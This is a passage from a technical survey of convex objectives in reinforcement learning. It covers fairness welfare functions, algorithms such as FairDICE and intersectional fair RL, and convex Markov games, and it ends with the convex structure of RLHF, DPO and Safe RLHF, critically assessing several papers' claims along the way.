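This is linear in the two occupancies. Deng and colleagues also consider equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among qualified applicants. Each rate is the ratio of approved qualified applicants to all qualified applicants. Earlier decisions affect both numbers, so the constraint is generally not convex.

Even demographic parity becomes difficult once the policy has to ignore $y$, which the bank can't observe when it decides. Within each group, the approval rate at a given score must be the same for qualified and unqualified applicants:

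$$\frac{d_h(x,1,1)}{\sum_a d_h(x,1,a)}=\frac{d_h(x,0,1)}{\sum_a d_h(x,0,a)}.$$

Multiplying out the fractions leaves products of unknown occupancies, so the feasible set is no longer convex in general. For example, suppose one policy approves everyone with a certain score. Because of its earlier decisions, 30% of the group have that score and are qualified, while 10% have it and are unqualified. Another policy rejects everyone with that score, and its two percentages are reversed. Neither policy uses $y$, but if we average their occupancies, the approval rate at that score is 75% for qualified applicants and 25% for unqualified ones. A policy with these approval rates would have to depend on $y$.

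The bank can achieve the same average occupancy without observing $y$ if it draws one of the two policies at the start and remembers which one it drew. Deng and colleagues look for policies that don't need this memory, and note that the resulting optimisation problems are generally NP-hard. A similar constraint arises if the policy must ignore group membership.

### Fair on average or fair every time

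All the welfare functions so far score expected returns. A designer could instead apply $W$ to the returns in each run and then average the scores. For a concave $W$, this expected welfare is at most the welfare of expected returns, again by Jensen's inequality. The occupancy measure determines the welfare of expected returns but not the expected welfare. Fan and colleagues prefer expected welfare. In their example, one policy gives two users returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each of them slightly less than 0.5. The welfare of expected returns is higher for the first policy, but expected Nash welfare is higher for the second because the first leaves one user with nothing in each run.

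Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that expected welfare can't guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that one must optimise the welfare of expected returns. Nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ, but it doesn't show which is fairer. Their method also adjusts the policy to the rewards each person has received so far in the run. Maximising expected welfare can require this adjustment, but a policy that uses only the current state and the time can maximise the welfare of expected returns.

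Both objectives can treat a group unfairly. In the fork, the welfare of expected returns is highest at $p=0.5$ under Nash welfare, and the group that loses the coin toss can object that it only had a chance of a benefit. Maximizing expected welfare can deny a group even that chance. With $\alpha=0.5$, a run to the left scores about 1.90 and a run to the right about 3.79, so expected welfare is highest if the agent always goes right, and A never gets anything. The welfare of expected returns is instead highest at $p=0.2$. Under expected Nash welfare or max-min, all policies in the fork score the same, because one group gets nothing in every run.

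Which complaint matters more depends partly on who experiences the runs. If a delivery company serves the same customers every day, each customer's average over many days will be close to their expected return. If the agent distributes a scarce treatment only once, no later run can compensate the people who miss out. When A and B are large groups and each run affects different members, expected returns measure the group averages but not the inequality within each group.

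The choice also affects how hard the problem is to solve. Fan and colleagues prove that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard even in a deterministic environment, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. In their proof, the agent gives indivisible items to users one at a time. If the objective is instead the welfare of expected returns, a lottery over who gets an item counts as dividing it, so the problem becomes convex.

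### Notions of fairness that do not fit

Individual fairness requires treating similar people alike. One version limits the difference $|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s')|$ between two people's probabilities of receiving decision $a$ by how different their states $s$ and $s'$ are. Each probability is a ratio of occupancies, so the constraint is generally not convex in the occupancy, which is the same difficulty that a hidden attribute creates.

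Reuel and Ma describe a different notion of fairness, which Jabbari and colleagues introduced in 2017. An algorithm may choose one action with a higher probability than another only if that action has a higher long-term value under optimal behaviour. This rule compares actions rather than people's returns, so it isn't a welfare function. If the values are known, the rule becomes a linear constraint, $d(s,a)\le d(s,a')$, whenever the value of $a$ in state $s$ is no higher than that of $a'$. An optimal policy that breaks ties evenly satisfies all of these constraints. But Jabbari and colleagues impose the rule while the algorithm is still learning the values, which an objective for the final policy can't express.

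Other claims depend on what has already happened. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) compare two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, B has none after two months. Alamdari and colleagues therefore distinguish four types of fairness by when it is assessed: long-term fairness only at the end, periodic fairness at regular intervals, anytime fairness after every step, and bounded fairness whenever a condition holds, such as after each million doses.

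A goal can depend on timing and still fit a convex MDP. If each step has its own occupancy measure, the expected number of doses that a country has received by any month is linear in those measures, so a concave function of these expected totals is still a valid objective. However, no function of occupancy can express fairness in the history that actually occurs. Alamdari and colleagues use the example of giving 24 doughnuts to three children, one at a time. If the agent picks a child at random each time, each child gets eight on average, but all three get exactly eight in only about 3% of runs. An agent that keeps count can give each child eight in every run.

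Adding the running totals to the state makes such goals easier to handle, but the number of possible totals grows with the length of the run. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes discounting past benefits in these totals, so that the memory needed doesn't depend on how long the process has lasted. If each step multiplies the old totals by 0.9, a benefit from ten steps ago counts for about 35% as much as a new one. Old inequalities therefore gradually stop affecting the objective, which people disadvantaged early on may not accept.

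## What have fairness methods of this kind achieved?

A planner who knows the environment can find a fair policy by convex optimisation. Researchers have since worked on harder cases, in which the planner must learn the environment, has only data collected earlier, must protect a very large number of groups, or doesn't know in advance which trade-off people will prefer. Others have removed the planner and given each agent its own concave utility.

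### Learning a fair policy by trial and error

Ju and colleagues consider a central planner who serves $N$ agents, such as jobs that compete for one machine. Each run, or episode, lasts $H$ steps. The planner knows neither the transition probabilities nor the average rewards, but after each step it observes every agent's reward. In each episode, their algorithm does the following:

1. It averages the rewards and transitions observed so far.
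2. It puts a confidence interval around each average. The interval is wide for actions that the planner has rarely tried. With high probability, all the intervals contain the true values.
3. It finds the policy with the highest welfare in the most favourable environment that the intervals allow.
4. It runs this policy for one episode and adds the results to the data.

The third step encourages exploration, because wide intervals make rarely tried actions look attractive. As stated, it is not a convex problem, since it multiplies unknown occupancies by unknown transition probabilities. The rewards are easy to handle. Welfare never falls when a reward rises, so the algorithm sets each reward to the top of its interval. For the transitions, it optimises over

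$$z_h(s,a,s')=d_h(s,a)\,P_h(s'\mid s,a),$$

the probability that at step $h$ the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then moves to $s'$. If $\hat P$ is the estimated transition probability and $b$ is half the width of its interval, the interval becomes the constraint

$$(\hat P-b)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y)\ \le\ z_h(s,a,s')\ \le\ (\hat P+b)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y),$$

which is linear in $z$. For example, if an action led to $s'$ in 6 of 10 attempts and $b=0.2$, the plan may assume that between 40% and 80% of the flow from that action goes to $s'$.

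With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total shortfall in welfare over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$C_F\,H^2NS\sqrt{AK},$$

apart from logarithms and terms that matter less as $K$ grows. The constant $C_F$ measures how sharply welfare can react to a change in the agents' returns. If every agent's return is at least $\epsilon$ under every policy, $C_F$ is $1/\epsilon$ for Nash welfare and $\epsilon^{-\alpha}$ for α-fairness. With $\epsilon=0.1$, this gives 10 for Nash welfare and 100 for $\alpha=2$. Ju and colleagues remark that $C_F$ falls as $\alpha$ rises, but this is true only if $\epsilon$ is greater than 1. For max-min, $C_F$ is $1/N$, so the number of agents cancels out of the bound.

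The average shortfall per episode therefore falls like $1/\sqrt K$. Because welfare is concave, a mixture of the $K$ policies has at least their average welfare. With the other quantities fixed, reducing the shortfall to $\eta$ takes about $C_F^2/\eta^2$ episodes. The printed version has $C_F$ instead of $C_F^2$, which doesn't follow from the regret bound when $C_F$ is greater than 1.

Mandal and Gan had earlier proved a bound for the product of the agents' returns that grows like $H^N$. Ju and colleagues' bound for the sum of the returns' logarithms grows only like $NH^2$, but they acknowledge that the two bounds are for losses measured on different scales. Their method has a clearer advantage in computation, because Mandal and Gan's algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem with infinitely many variables.

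Ju and colleagues ran tiny experiments on randomly generated environments with two states, two actions, two agents and three steps per episode. For each of three welfare functions, their algorithm came very close to the optimum after about 550 episodes. They also developed a policy gradient method for large state spaces. For Nash welfare, this method divides the gradient of each agent's return by that return. On the same toy problem, a small neural network trained with this method came close to the optimum within 1,000 iterations of 20 episodes each.

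### Learning from logged data

Trying out policies can be too expensive or dangerous. Offline methods instead learn from a fixed dataset that some earlier policy produced. In their offline version, Ju and colleagues replace optimism with pessimism. They lower each estimated reward to

$$\underline r_i(s,a)=\hat r_i(s,a)-b^r(s,a)-H\sum_{s'}b^p(s,a,s'),$$

where $b^r$ and $b^p$ are the uncertainties in the reward and the transitions, and then maximise welfare using the estimated transitions. With high probability, no agent's true return is lower than its pessimistic return, so a policy can't look good merely because the data are sparse.

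The loss in welfare is at most $2NC_F$ times the expected sum of these deductions over a run of the optimal fair policy. The data therefore need to cover only what that policy would do, not the whole environment. The guarantee also requires every agent's pessimistic return to be at least $\epsilon$. This condition seems most likely to fail for a group that the earlier policy neglected, because the data contain few examples of actions that benefit that group. Offline learning may thus be least reliable for the people a fairness method is meant to help. Ju and colleagues did not test the offline version.

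*FairDICE* presents an offline method of the same name that works with neural networks. Instead of confidence intervals, it uses a penalty for departing from the data:

$$\max_{d\in\mathcal K}\ \sum_i u_i\big(J_i(d)\big)-\beta\,\mathbb E_{d_D}\big[f(w)\big],\qquad w=\frac{d}{d_D}.$$

Here $d_D$ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and $w$ is the ratio of the policy's occupancy of each pair to the pair's share of the data. Each $u_i$ is a concave function such as the logarithm, and $f$ is a convex function such as $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$.

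Welfare applies a concave function to each return, so sampling errors in the returns bias the welfare estimate even if they average out to zero. The method therefore introduces a separate variable $k_i$ for each return and requires $J_i(d)=k_i$. The Lagrange multiplier $\omega_i$ of each constraint acts as a weight on objective $i$. At the optimum, $\omega_i=u_i'(J_i)$, which is $1/J_i$ for Nash welfare. The recovered reward of a convex MDP uses the same weights.

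The algorithm learns the weights together with a function $\nu(s)$, which plays the role of a state's value. It repeats three steps:

1. For each state-action pair in a batch of data, it computes the advantage $e(s,a)=\sum_i\omega_i r_i(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)$.
2. It adjusts $\nu$ and the weights to reduce a loss. For Nash welfare, the loss is
$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}[\nu(s)]+\beta\,\mathbb E_{d_D}\big[f^*(e/\beta)\big]-\sum_i(1+\log\omega_i),$$
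where $f^*$ is the conjugate of $f$ over non-negative arguments.
3. It trains the policy to imitate the actions in the data, but gives each one a weight of $\max\{0,(f')^{-1}(e/\beta)\}$. This is the estimated ratio of the fair policy's occupancy to that of the data.

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\omega_i$ is $J_i-1/\omega_i$. This is zero at the minimum, where $\omega_i=1/J_i$, so minimizing the loss gives the right weights without a search.

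A small example shows what the penalty does to the weights. In an MDP with one state, the first action gives rewards of 1 and 4 on two objectives, and the second gives 3 and 1. Nash welfare is highest when the policy takes the first action with probability 0.583. The returns are then 1.83 and 2.75, so the weights are 0.545 and 0.364. With these weights fixed, both actions have a weighted reward of 2.0, so every policy is optimal.

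Now suppose that the first action makes up 70% of the actions in the data, and $\beta=1$. The best probability of the first action moves to 0.661, and the weights become 0.596 and 0.335. The second action is now worth more, 2.12 against 1.94, but the penalty stops the policy from moving further from the data. Even with the weights fixed, 0.661 is the only optimum. An ordinary weighted-sum method with the same penalty could therefore find the fair policy if it were given the weights, but the weights depend on that policy's returns.

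The first test used a grid of four rooms with three goals, one for each objective. The data came from 300 runs of a random policy. The table compares that policy with two that the method learned from the data, one to maximize the sum of returns and one to maximize Nash welfare. Jain's index equals 1 if all objectives have the same return.

| Policy | Sum of returns | Sum of log returns | Jain's index |
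|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.024 | −16.10 | 0.710 |
| Trained on the sum | 0.086 | −17.33 | 0.500 |
| Trained on Nash welfare | 0.082 | −10.77 | 0.996 |

The method also did well on D4MORL, a benchmark of simulated robots with two or three objectives, such as speed and energy efficiency. The experimenters compared it with three methods that take the weights as an input, and tried each of these with 30 sets of weights on the two-objective tasks and 50 on the three-objective task. On the two-objective tasks, a single *FairDICE* policy matched or exceeded the best Nash welfare that this search found. *FairDICE* still needs tuning, because the best value of $\beta$ varies between tasks. On a simulated swimmer, for example, Nash welfare fell as the penalty became weaker, probably because the data already contained well-balanced behaviour.

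D4MORL also rescales each reward to run from 0 to 1, which includes subtracting the lowest value in the data. Nash welfare is sensitive to such shifts, so this convention partly determines what counts as a fair balance between speed and energy.

### Protecting very many groups

A policy can treat women and men equally, and rich and poor people equally, but still neglect poor women. With $m$ yes-or-no attributes, there are $2^m$ such intersectional groups, or about a million for 20 attributes. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that never have to list every group.

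In their model, each state belongs to one or more groups, and all of these groups receive the reward that the agent collects there. The goal is to maximise the total reward while giving every group at least a threshold amount. As in other constrained convex MDPs, the solution is a game. A regulator gives each group $g$ a weight $\omega_g\ge0$, with a limit $C$ on their sum, and a learner trains on the reward

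$$r(s,a)\Big(1+\sum_{g\ \text{containing}\ s}\omega_g\Big),$$

minus a constant. If one group has weight 2 and the others have weight 0, rewards in its states count three times as much as elsewhere.

The learner solves an ordinary RL problem, so the algorithms assume an oracle, a subroutine that solves any such problem. The regulator uses a second oracle to find the group with the lowest reward. Always choosing the group that has done worst so far can make the regulator's choices unstable, so two of the three algorithms add random noise to the record of past rewards before the regulator chooses.

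- If there are few states, the regulator adds noise to the record of each one. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but with the sixth power of the number of states. With ten states, $C=25$ and an average regret of 0.1, the bound is about 2 trillion rounds.
- If there are many states, the regulator adds made-up observations with random rewards at a small set of states that tells any two groups apart. For groups defined by combinations of $m$ attributes, $m$ states are enough. The number of rounds is then polynomial in $m$ and doesn't depend on the number of states, but each round involves solving a large RL problem.
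- For arbitrary groups, both players respond to the other's average behaviour so far. This method, fictitious play, is simple and converges in the limit, but in the worst case it can be exponentially slow.

The output is a mixture of policies that meets the thresholds on average, but individual policies in it may violate them badly. Eaton and colleagues describe a fix that penalises each policy's violations without giving credit for exceeding a threshold elsewhere. This protects against drawing a bad policy from the mixture, but a single run of a randomised policy can still leave a group with little.

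Empty groups also create a problem. If an intersection contains no states, its reward is zero under every policy, so no policy can meet a positive threshold for every group, and the lowest group reward is always zero. Among a million intersections, many may well be empty, so the designer has to exclude them or set separate thresholds, which the framework allows. Small groups have a milder version of the problem, because a group's reward is a total that isn't adjusted for the group's size.

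Eaton and colleagues tested fictitious play on a small random network in which well-connected nodes attract more connections. The nodes form three groups. The agent earns 0.1 per step at nodes with one or two connections, 0.2 at nodes with three, and 0.3 at the rest. The reward-maximising policy moves to a node in the top group and stays there. The learned mixture met the threshold of 0.04 per step for all three groups after a few iterations. Only one node had exactly three connections, so the agent had to visit it far more often than any other. The experiment shows that the game can work, but it doesn't test many intersecting groups, because it has only three and they don't overlap.

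### Sets of fair policies

A designer may not know before training how much priority to give to the worst-off. Siddique and colleagues therefore train one neural network that takes the weights of the generalised Gini welfare function as an input, so that users can choose the weights later. For each action, the network estimates the returns to all objectives. There are three versions:

- F-MDQ extends Envelope, an existing method for weighted sums, by choosing the action whose returns have the highest Gini welfare.
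- FN-MDQ adds the rewards received so far in the run to the state.
- FNS-MDQ also lets the policy randomise.

Tracking past rewards matters because an action can look fair on its own but increase an existing inequality. In one example, two objectives have already received (10, 0), and the agent can choose an action that adds (0, 10) or one that adds (5, 5). With Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the future rewards alone have a welfare of 2 and 5, so an agent that considered only those would choose the second action. But the totals would be (10, 10) and (15, 5), with a welfare of 10 and 7, so the first action is better.

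Siddique and colleagues conclude that non-stationary policies, which can use the history of a run, are fairer than stationary ones. Their proof shows only that the best non-stationary policy is at least as good as the best stationary one. Their objective is the welfare of expected returns, which depends only on the occupancy measure, so some stationary policy does equally well if it is allowed to randomise. In their example, a stationary policy that always takes the first action is already optimal. The example does show that an algorithm shouldn't choose actions by looking at future rewards alone. Memory can help if the policy must be deterministic, for instance by letting it alternate between objectives, or if fairness has to hold within each run.

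Randomisation can raise welfare, as in the fork, but the printed update for FNS-MDQ misses this gain because it averages the welfare of the individual actions instead of computing the welfare of their average returns. If two actions lead to (10, 0) and (0, 10), a coin toss between them gives expected returns of (5, 5). With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the coin toss has a welfare of 5, but the update gives it 2, the same as either action alone.

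The experiments used three simulated tasks: balancing populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resources on a 5-by-5 grid, and showing advertisements for seven products. All three versions had higher Gini welfare than the baselines, and FNS-MDQ generally did best. Siddique and colleagues also measured hypervolume, the volume of the space of returns that a set of policies matches or exceeds. On the resource task, FNS-MDQ scored 24.4 and Envelope 17.5. On the advertising task, they scored 10.62 and 10.55, but this difference is much smaller than the variation reported for FNS-MDQ, which was more than 2.

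### How much total return does fairness cost?

The utilitarian optimum has the highest possible total return, so fairness can only reduce the total or leave it unchanged. In the four-room experiment, switching from the sum to Nash welfare reduced the total by about 5%. The reduction was larger in Eaton and colleagues' network, where the agent must spend at least 40% of its time in the lowest-reward group and 20% in the middle one to meet the threshold of 0.04. The average reward can then be at most 0.20, compared with 0.30 for an agent that stays in the top group. Equal rewards for all groups would reduce it to at most 0.164. These results are weak evidence of how much fairness reduces total reward in general, because they depend on how the experiments' designers set the rewards.

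In Siddique and colleagues' resource task, FNS-MDQ achieved higher welfare than the baselines and also collected more resources in total. This doesn't mean that fairness can be improved without reducing total resources, because the researchers averaged each measure over all the policies in a method's final set. The baselines learn policies for a wide range of trade-offs, including some that strongly favour one objective, and these can lower both the average fairness and the average total.

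The baselines were also trained for different goals. Envelope and another baseline maximise weighted sums, and the third tries to reach specified returns. None was designed for fairness, so their lower Gini welfare is unsurprising. In one test on the sea otters and abalone, Siddique and colleagues gave the methods weights such as (0.1, 0.9) and criticised Envelope for producing unbalanced populations. But Envelope is designed to favour one species when given such weights, whereas the Gini function assigns them by rank and so can't be set to favour a particular species. A stronger test would compare the new methods with earlier algorithms that also maximise Gini welfare.

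*FairDICE* makes a fairer comparison, because it chose the baselines' weights according to the Nash welfare they achieved, but it did not train the baselines directly on Nash welfare. Ju and colleagues compared their algorithm only with the known optimum, and Eaton and colleagues compared theirs with the reward-maximising policy. The four works use different welfare functions and environments, so their results don't show which method is best.

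All of these experiments were simulations, and none of the four works reports a deployment. Most of the simulations balance a robot's speed against its energy use, or gold against stones, and don't represent people. The otter and abalone task is the closest to a real decision, since it follows a published ecological model, but its welfare function compares the population densities of two species. The experiments therefore show that algorithms can balance several returns, but not that people would regard the resulting policies as fair.

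### When every agent has its own utility

In all of these methods, a central planner chooses the policy. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) instead studies several players who share an environment and each choose their own policy. Each player's utility is concave in its own occupancy measure. If the others keep their policies fixed, a player faces an ordinary convex MDP. But every player's actions can affect the transitions, so when one player changes its policy, the others' occupancy polytopes can change too.

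A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. For ordinary Markov games, in which each player maximises a sum of rewards, the standard existence proof uses value functions and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires each player's set of best responses to be convex. With concave utilities there are no value functions in general, and the best responses form a convex set of occupancies but not a convex set of policies. Working with occupancies throughout doesn't solve the problem, because the set of occupancies the players can jointly produce isn't convex.

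Gemp and colleagues instead use a more general fixed-point argument, which requires only that each set of best responses be contractible, meaning that it can be shrunk continuously to a single point. In the simplest case, the player visits every state, so each occupancy belongs to exactly one policy. The best responses then form a convex set of occupancies, which can be shrunk along straight lines. Converting each occupancy along these lines into its policy shrinks the set of best-response policies continuously too, though usually along curves. An equilibrium therefore exists in which each player uses a single stationary policy, possibly randomised.

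Finding an equilibrium is at least as hard as in ordinary Markov games, where no efficient general method is known. Gemp and colleagues measure how far a set of policies is from equilibrium by its exploitability, the most that any player could gain by switching alone. Computing this requires solving a convex MDP for every player, so they minimise a cheaper upper bound. They add a small entropy bonus of size $\tau$ to each utility and compute the part of each player's gradient that points in a feasible direction. If $L$ is the sum of the squared lengths of these gradients for $n$ players, then

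$$\text{exploitability}\ \le\ \tau\log\big(S\max_i A_i\big)+\sqrt{2nL},$$

where $A_i$ is the number of actions of player $i$. With ten states, four actions per player and $\tau=0.01$, the first term is only 0.037. The algorithm reduces $L$ by adjusting all the policies together and gradually lowers $\tau$. It has no convergence guarantee, because $L$ is not a convex function of the policies.

One use of the model is to choose among equilibria that favour different players. Suppose two players gain only if they choose the same side. On the left, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1, and on the right these payoffs are reversed. "Both always left" and "both always right" are equilibria, but each favours one player. Taking turns would give both an average of 1.5. If each player's utility is reduced by 1.5 times the difference in payoffs, the second player's utility is $-0.5$ when both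 always go left. That player would rather switch sides and get nothing, so "both always left" is no longer an equilibrium.

Gemp and colleagues modeled fairness with a penalty that applies in each state, and reported fair solutions in a repeated asymmetric coordination game. Because the penalty is part of the players' utilities, the result doesn't show that purely self-interested players would reach a fair outcome. In a separate experiment on the prisoner's dilemma, they used imitation of human play as a temporary objective. The resulting policies were close to the human ones, but gave each player a higher utility and were about a thousand times less exploitable.

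*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) gives a convergence guarantee for two players with exactly opposed utilities, each improving its own policy by gradient steps. Such steps alone can cycle even in games with one state and linear utilities, so the method subtracts a small multiple of $\lVert d_2\rVert^2$ from the objective, where $d_2$ is the occupancy of the maximising player. This gives that player a unique best response, which changes smoothly as the opponent's policy changes.

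In one version of the algorithm, the maximising player takes many steps for each step the opponent takes. In the other, the players alternate and use step sizes of different orders. Both versions reach an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps and samples that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the inverse of the error. The players don't need to reveal their policies to each other, since the guarantee allows for inexact gradients. However, the guarantee requires every state to have a positive chance of being the starting state, and both players must sometimes act at random to keep exploring. It applies to zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, so it doesn't extend to coordination games, where both players can gain from a fair arrangement.

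## Where do convex objectives appear in learning from human feedback?

The fairness methods start from rewards that a designer has written down. For a task such as answering questions helpfully, nobody knows how to write down a good reward, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits one to people's judgements. Developers of large language models use RLHF to make their models more helpful and less harmful. The final training stage of RLHF maximises a concave function of the occupancy measure.

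### From comparisons to a policy

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe the standard pipeline. Developers first train the model on example answers, which produces a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $R(x,y)$, and that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

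$$\sigma\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If raters prefer one answer three times out of four, its reward is $\log 3\approx1.10$ higher than the other's. The developers fit a reward model, usually another neural network, by choosing the rewards that make the observed comparisons most likely. Finally, they train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}R(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

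where $D$ is the distribution of prompts and $\beta>0$ sets the size of the KL penalty. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, and where the quality of the language is known to be reasonable.

### The occupancy measure of a language model

Suppose that the prompt is the state and the complete answer is the action. The run ends after one answer, so the occupancy measure is

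$$d(x,y)=D(x)\,\pi(y\mid x).$$

The conservation law reduces to $\sum_y d(x,y)=D(x)$, since the model decides how to answer but not what people ask. In terms of $d$, the training objective is

$$F(d)=\sum_{x,y}R(x,y)\,d(x,y)-\beta\sum_{x,y}d(x,y)\log\frac{d(x,y)}{D(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The first sum is linear in $d$. The second is the KL divergence between the occupancies of the trained policy and the reference policy, which is convex, so $F$ is concave and RLHF is a convex MDP. Papers on RLHF rarely use this name. For example, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) calls a version with one constraint a one-stage stochastic control problem.

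Because $D$ is fixed, the occupancy is a linear function of the answer probabilities, so the objective is also concave in those probabilities. It is generally not concave in the weights of the neural network that computes them.

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) defines the occupancy of a state in this setting as the probability that the model passes through it. Each text can arise in only one way, so the occupancies of the final states are the probabilities of complete answers. The KL penalty for a complete answer is the expected sum of the penalties for its tokens, so the modified Bellman equation for KL-regularised RL also applies here.

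### The optimal policy

The best policy for this objective has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the definition for $R$ and substituting the result into the objective turns its value at a single prompt into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

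The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only if $\pi=\pi^*$. RLHF with a KL penalty is therefore the same problem as matching the target distribution $q(x,y)=D(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior and $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence that updates it.

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.4, and raters prefer A three times out of four. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds of A rise by a factor of $e^{1.10/0.5}=9$, from 2:3 to 6:1, so the best policy gives A with probability 0.86. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give A.

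*From Approximation to Emergence* stresses the difference between this optimum and the algorithm used to find it. Nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt, so developers often use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. PPO only approximates the optimum, so a trained model may be some distance from $\pi^*$.

### The recovered reward and direct preference optimisation

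Up to a constant, the gradient of $F$ gives the recovered reward

$$r(x,y)=R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

At the start of training, $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the recovered reward equals the human reward $R$. As the policy gives an answer more often, the recovered reward for that answer falls. At the optimum it equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every answer to the prompt. In the example, if B has a human reward of 0, both answers have a recovered reward of 0.72 at the optimum, just as the two sides of the fork tie under the entropy reward at $p=1/2$. Shifting probability from one answer to the other then no longer improves the objective.

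Setting the recovered reward equal to $\beta\log Z(x)$ and rearranging gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

So the optimal policy reveals the human reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this identity to skip the reward model. It substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because both answers share a prompt. If $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other, DPO trains the policy by minimising the average of

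$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

In the two-answer example, the loss is lowest when the odds of A are nine times the reference odds, which gives the same policy as before.

The cancellation is harder to reproduce when a run has many steps with uncertain outcomes. For that case, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) penalises the KL divergence between occupancy measures and finds that the gradient depends nonlinearly on the policy, which makes DPO difficult to extend. This penalty differs from one on the policy's choices because it penalises differences in how much time the agent spends in each state. In the fork with a reference of $p=1/2$, it is ten times as large as the occupancy-weighted KL divergence between the two policies, because the agent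 chooses a side only at the start, which has an occupancy of 0.1.

### Helpful answers within a limit on harm

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, for instance when somebody asks for dangerous instructions. Safe RLHF, a framework that Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore collects separate comparisons for the two. It maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. If $R_1$ is the reward for helpfulness and $R_2$ the reward for harmlessness, shifted so that the limit is zero, the problem is

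$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E[R_1]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E[R_2]\ge0.$$

The constraint is linear in the occupancy measure, so the problem is still a convex MDP and the game for constrained problems applies. The policy player trains on $R_1+\lambda R_2$ with the KL penalty, where $\lambda\ge0$ is the multiplier.

The limit holds only on average, so a model could meet it by answering most prompts very safely and a few very harmfully. Latham and Moharrami point out that such a guarantee doesn't cover individual prompts or answers, or a change in the questions people ask.

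Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 1 to the harmlessness reward of every answer leaves the probability of every comparison unchanged, but a policy with an average of $-0.5$ now scores 0.5 and satisfies the limit. Such constants cancel in DPO, but they affect a constraint with an absolute threshold, which therefore needs additional information. In Safe RLHF, raters also label whether an answer is harmful, which helps to fix the zero point. Latham and Moharrami suggest instead requiring an improvement over the reference policy. The constants then cancel again, but the constraint no longer guarantees any absolute level of safety.

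### Why the last policy can oscillate

The usual guarantee for such games covers the average over all rounds, but developers normally deploy the last model. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with games in which the payoff is linear in each player's choice. In the simplest case, one player chooses $x$ to maximise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time, then

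$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\alpha^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

The players therefore spiral away from the solution, however small the steps are.

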